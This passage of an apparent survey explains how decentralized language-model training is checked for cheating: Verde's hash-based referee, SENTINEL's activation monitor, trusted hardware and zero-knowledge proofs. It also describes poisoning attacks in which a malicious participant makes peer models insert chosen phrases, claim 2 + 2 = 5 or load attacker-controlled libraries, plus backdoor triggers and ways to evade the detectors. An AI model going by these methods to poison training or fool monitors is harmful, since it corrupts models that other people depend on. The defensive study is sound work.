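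For this, the workers can send hashes instead of their weights. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if even one weight changes. Verde also replaces the ten rounds of messages with fewer, longer rounds. For example, each worker could first send 32 hashes, one for every 32 steps. Once the referee has found the 32 steps in which the disagreement began, both workers repeat them and send a hash for each. This takes two rounds, and each worker repeats only about 3% of its training.

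Repeating a single step of a large model is still a lot of work for the referee, so Verde continues the search within the step, comparing hashes for each operation, such as a matrix multiplication. The referee repeats only the first operation on which the workers disagree. According to Arun and colleagues, this takes about a hundredth of the computation and communication needed to repeat the whole step.

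For this to work, honest workers must get exactly the same numbers, even on different hardware. Computers round after each addition, so the order of additions matters. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. But adding the two 0.4s first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. Graphics processors split long sums in different ways, so Arun and colleagues wrote a library that fixes the order. Fixing the order slows training. The last column of the table adds the cost of the second worker.

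| Task | Graphics processor | Extra time per worker | Total cost for two workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training Llama 1B | A100, 40 GB | 67% | 3.3 times |
| Training Llama 1B | T4, 16 GB | 374% | 9.5 times |
| Tuning an adapter for Llama 8B | A100, 80 GB | 126% | 4.5 times |
| Training DistilBERT | A100, 40 GB | 312% | 8.2 times |

The true overhead is probably higher, because the baseline is ordinary training at 32-bit precision, and developers usually train language models at lower precision to save time. The tested version supports only 32-bit numbers and one graphics processor per worker.

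Verde guarantees the right result if at least one worker is honest. If all of them collude and submit the same false result, there is no dispute for the referee to settle. Suppose one attacker controls a fifth of the workers in a large pool. If the client picks two at random, both belong to the attacker in 4% of jobs. With three workers, this falls to 0.8%, but the client pays for the training three times.

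### Models split by layers

In runs that split the model by layers, as Agora does, each participant receives numbers called activations from the layers before its own and sends its results to the next layers. Gradients then travel in the opposite direction. One false result can spoil the work of every participant further along.

Repeating all the work on a second machine would catch the cheats but halve the speed. Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues (2026), in *SENTINEL*, instead place trusted verifiers between the layers to look for unusual numbers. Several participants hold copies of the same layers, and the verifier keeps a running average of what they send:

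$$m_t = \beta\, m_{t-1} + (1-\beta)\,\bar h_t$$

Here $\bar h_t$ is the mean of the activations that the copies send in step $t$, and $\beta$ is 0.9. If the running average of one number is 0.50 and the new mean is 0.60, the average moves to 0.51. The verifier measures how far each participant's activations are from the average in four ways, including the share of numbers with the opposite sign. It checks gradients the same way. It bans a participant after five violations, or immediately after an extreme one, and cancels a violation after 100 steps without a new one.

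In the main experiment, 128 workers, a quarter of them malicious, trained a model with 0.6 billion parameters. The table gives F1 scores for detecting the malicious workers and the model's final loss without and with the detector. Without an attack, the loss was 3.82.

| What malicious workers sent | Activations: F1 | Activations: loss | Gradients: F1 | Gradients: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 1.00 | 11.76 → 3.81 | 1.00 | 3.94 → 3.83 |
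| Random numbers | 1.00 | 7.78 → 3.83 | 1.00 | 9.60 → 3.82 |
| Their own results from 100 steps earlier | 0.94 | 7.68 → 3.84 | 1.00 | 10.16 → 3.83 |
| Results with every sign reversed | 1.00 | 4.11 → 3.82 | 0.00 | 3.89 → 3.89 |
| Results with 1% of signs reversed | 1.00 | 4.67 → 3.83 | 0.00 | 3.98 → 3.99 |

A free-rider might also send what the top three rows describe to avoid the work, so these rows give some of the most direct evidence on catching free-riders in language-model training. A free-rider could also pass on the activations it received without changing them. These may look more plausible than zeros, because each layer of a language model adds a correction to its input. Dolatabadi and colleagues don't describe this attack.

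The detector missed every worker that reversed the signs of gradients. Dolatabadi and colleagues argue that undetected attacks do little damage, and across more than 75 attack set-ups the most harmful attacks were generally the easiest to catch. But a loss of 3.99 instead of 3.82 means perplexity is about 19% higher, which a developer would probably not consider negligible.

The introduction reports F1 scores consistently above 0.9, while the conclusion reports scores above 0.85. When workers used a mixture of attacks, the scores were between 0.87 and 0.90. The detector scored 0.80 on a model with 4 billion parameters because it missed almost a third of the malicious workers. With 1.2 billion parameters, it missed all the workers that added noise to their activations. When workers sent old activations, most of the workers it flagged were honest.

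An attacker that knew the method and kept its own running average did no better, and the detector caught it every time. That attack would have ruined the model without a detector, so the result doesn't show whether the detector would catch an attack with a small effect. Dolatabadi and colleagues also say that backdoors are outside the scope of their method. A worker could send ordinary activations in almost every step and still train its layers to respond to a rare trigger.

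The method requires a lot of trust in the operator, which runs the verifiers and the first and last layers. Training has to begin with only honest workers so that the averages start out right, and after that more than half the workers at every layer must be honest. In one example, a verifier costs about $0.15 an hour and a worker $1.21, so an operator could afford to run all the verifiers.

### Unmodified software and trusted hardware

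Pluralis Research, the company behind SENTINEL, also built Agora, whose public run produced the model Pluralis-8B. The monitoring that Avraham and colleagues describe for this run relies heavily on checking that each joining machine runs unmodified software. It does not include SENTINEL's comparison of activations.

It is unclear how this check works or how easily a machine's owner could fool it. Once a machine has joined, the operator cannot directly confirm that it is doing its work. The operator can see whether the machine is still connected and what figures it reports, such as how busy its graphics processor is.

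Machines with the same layers regularly average their weights, and each machine's share of the average depends on how many training samples it has processed. Each machine keeps this count itself, so the average depends on its software reporting the count correctly. If one of 16 equally fast machines claimed ten times its true number, its share would rise from 6% to 40%. A free-rider in federated averaging can likewise increase its share by overstating the size of its dataset. The processes that hand out the samples could provide a correct count, but Avraham and colleagues don't mention checking the machines' counts against it.

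Their account of the public run describes sudden departures and network faults but no attacks. Contributors made 3.3 million requests to join, and the system refused nearly all of them because the run was full or the request was malformed. Under 0.5% of refusals had other causes, but these are grouped into one category that covers modified software, outdated software, unreachable machines and invalid access tokens, so it is impossible to tell how many people tried to join with altered code. A free-rider that joined, stayed connected and returned plausible numbers might not have shown up in these records.

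Trusted hardware makes a software check harder to fool. The processor runs a program in a protected area that the machine's owner cannot read or change. In a step called attestation, it computes a hash of the program and signs the hash with a secret key built into the chip. Anyone can verify the signature with the manufacturer's public key, and so confirm which program is running without trusting the owner.

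They still have to trust the manufacturer and the chip, and the protected hardware in Google's keyboard system has known weaknesses. A participant with physical access to its own machine could exploit these more easily than an outsider. Google's keyboard models are also too small to show how much overhead the method would add for a large language model. Protecting the main processor would not be enough for such a model, because most of the training happens on graphics processors.

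### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets a participant show that it ran a program correctly without revealing the data it used. The verifier needs neither special hardware nor a second worker. A participant could publish a hash of its dataset before training and later prove that running the agreed training program on that dataset produces its update.

The obstacle is the computation needed to produce the proof, which Arun and colleagues put at no less than 10,000 times that of running the program. At that ratio, one minute of training would need about a week of proving on the same hardware. They cite results from 2024 in which proving a single forward pass through a network with 125 million parameters took over a minute and, in other work, proving one training step took about 15 minutes. At 15 minutes per step, the 60,000 steps of the Pluralis-8B run would take 625 days to prove,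 even if a larger model took no longer per step. These figures are two years old, so current systems may be faster, but they would have to be thousands of times faster to compete with Verde.

Proofs that limit an update's length are much easier to produce, because they don't cover the training behind the update.

### Poison in shared text

Some participants share text instead of weights. Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen (2025), in *Hail to the Thief*, studied a form of reinforcement learning in which several models answer the same questions and learn from each other's answers. A simple program gives an answer a reward of 1 if the final result is correct and the format is right, and 0 otherwise. Each model then compares the reward $r_i$ with the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the rewards for that question:

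$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

If one of four answers is correct, it gets a value of 1.73 and the others get -0.58. Training then makes every word of the correct answer more likely, whether or not that word contributed to the result. An attacker can therefore write a correct solution and insert something harmful into the reasoning.

In the experiments, one of four participants was malicious and the models had 1.5 billion parameters. Within about 40 rounds, the honest participants' models put a phrase chosen by the attacker into almost all their answers. In another test, they wrote that 2 + 2 = 5 about 90% of the time. In a programming task, over half of their solutions loaded a software library that the attacker could control.

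Blagoev and colleagues tried two defences. One uses the participant's own model to measure how probable each answer is. This works best if everyone has the same model. The other uses a language model to judge the answers. The defences stopped every attack except one that taught the models to write needlessly long answers.

The malicious participant carried out that attack by asking the shared model each question 80 times and submitting the longest answer with the highest reward. A check of where the text came from would not detect this, because the model had written the answer and the participant cheated in selecting it. A federation could prevent this by fixing the random numbers that each participant must use, so that there is only one valid answer to submit, and then repeating some of the work. Blagoev and colleagues suggest simply limiting the length of answers.

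### Checks on private data

Most of these methods work best on public text, because the verifier has to see what the participant trained on.

| Check | Who sees the data | What the result depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Proof-of-learning | The verifier, for the steps it repeats | A tolerance that cheats cannot exploit |
| Verde | All workers and the referee | At least one honest worker |
| SENTINEL | Verifiers see activations, which can reveal text | Trusted verifiers and an honest majority at each layer |
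| Trusted hardware | Only the protected program | The chip and its manufacturer |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Nobody but the participant | The cryptography |

Jia and colleagues allow for private data by having a participant publish hashes of its training examples and reveal the examples only if the verifier asks for them. The hashes prevent the participant from substituting other data afterwards. But a verifier that repeats 5% of the steps in each of ten passes through the data will still see about 40% of the records on average, because each pass shuffles them differently. A hospital could instead let an auditor repeat the steps on the hospital's own computers, so that the records never leave the building.

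The auditor would also have to see the hospital's individual update, which secure aggregation is meant to hide from the server. Trusted hardware could avoid this problem by masking the update inside the protected area before sending it. A zero-knowledge proof that the work was done could also apply to a hidden update, just as a proof of the update's length can.

With either method, the hospital could still have invented its records before training began. To rule that out, someone else would have to vouch for the data, such as a laboratory that signs its test results as it produces them.
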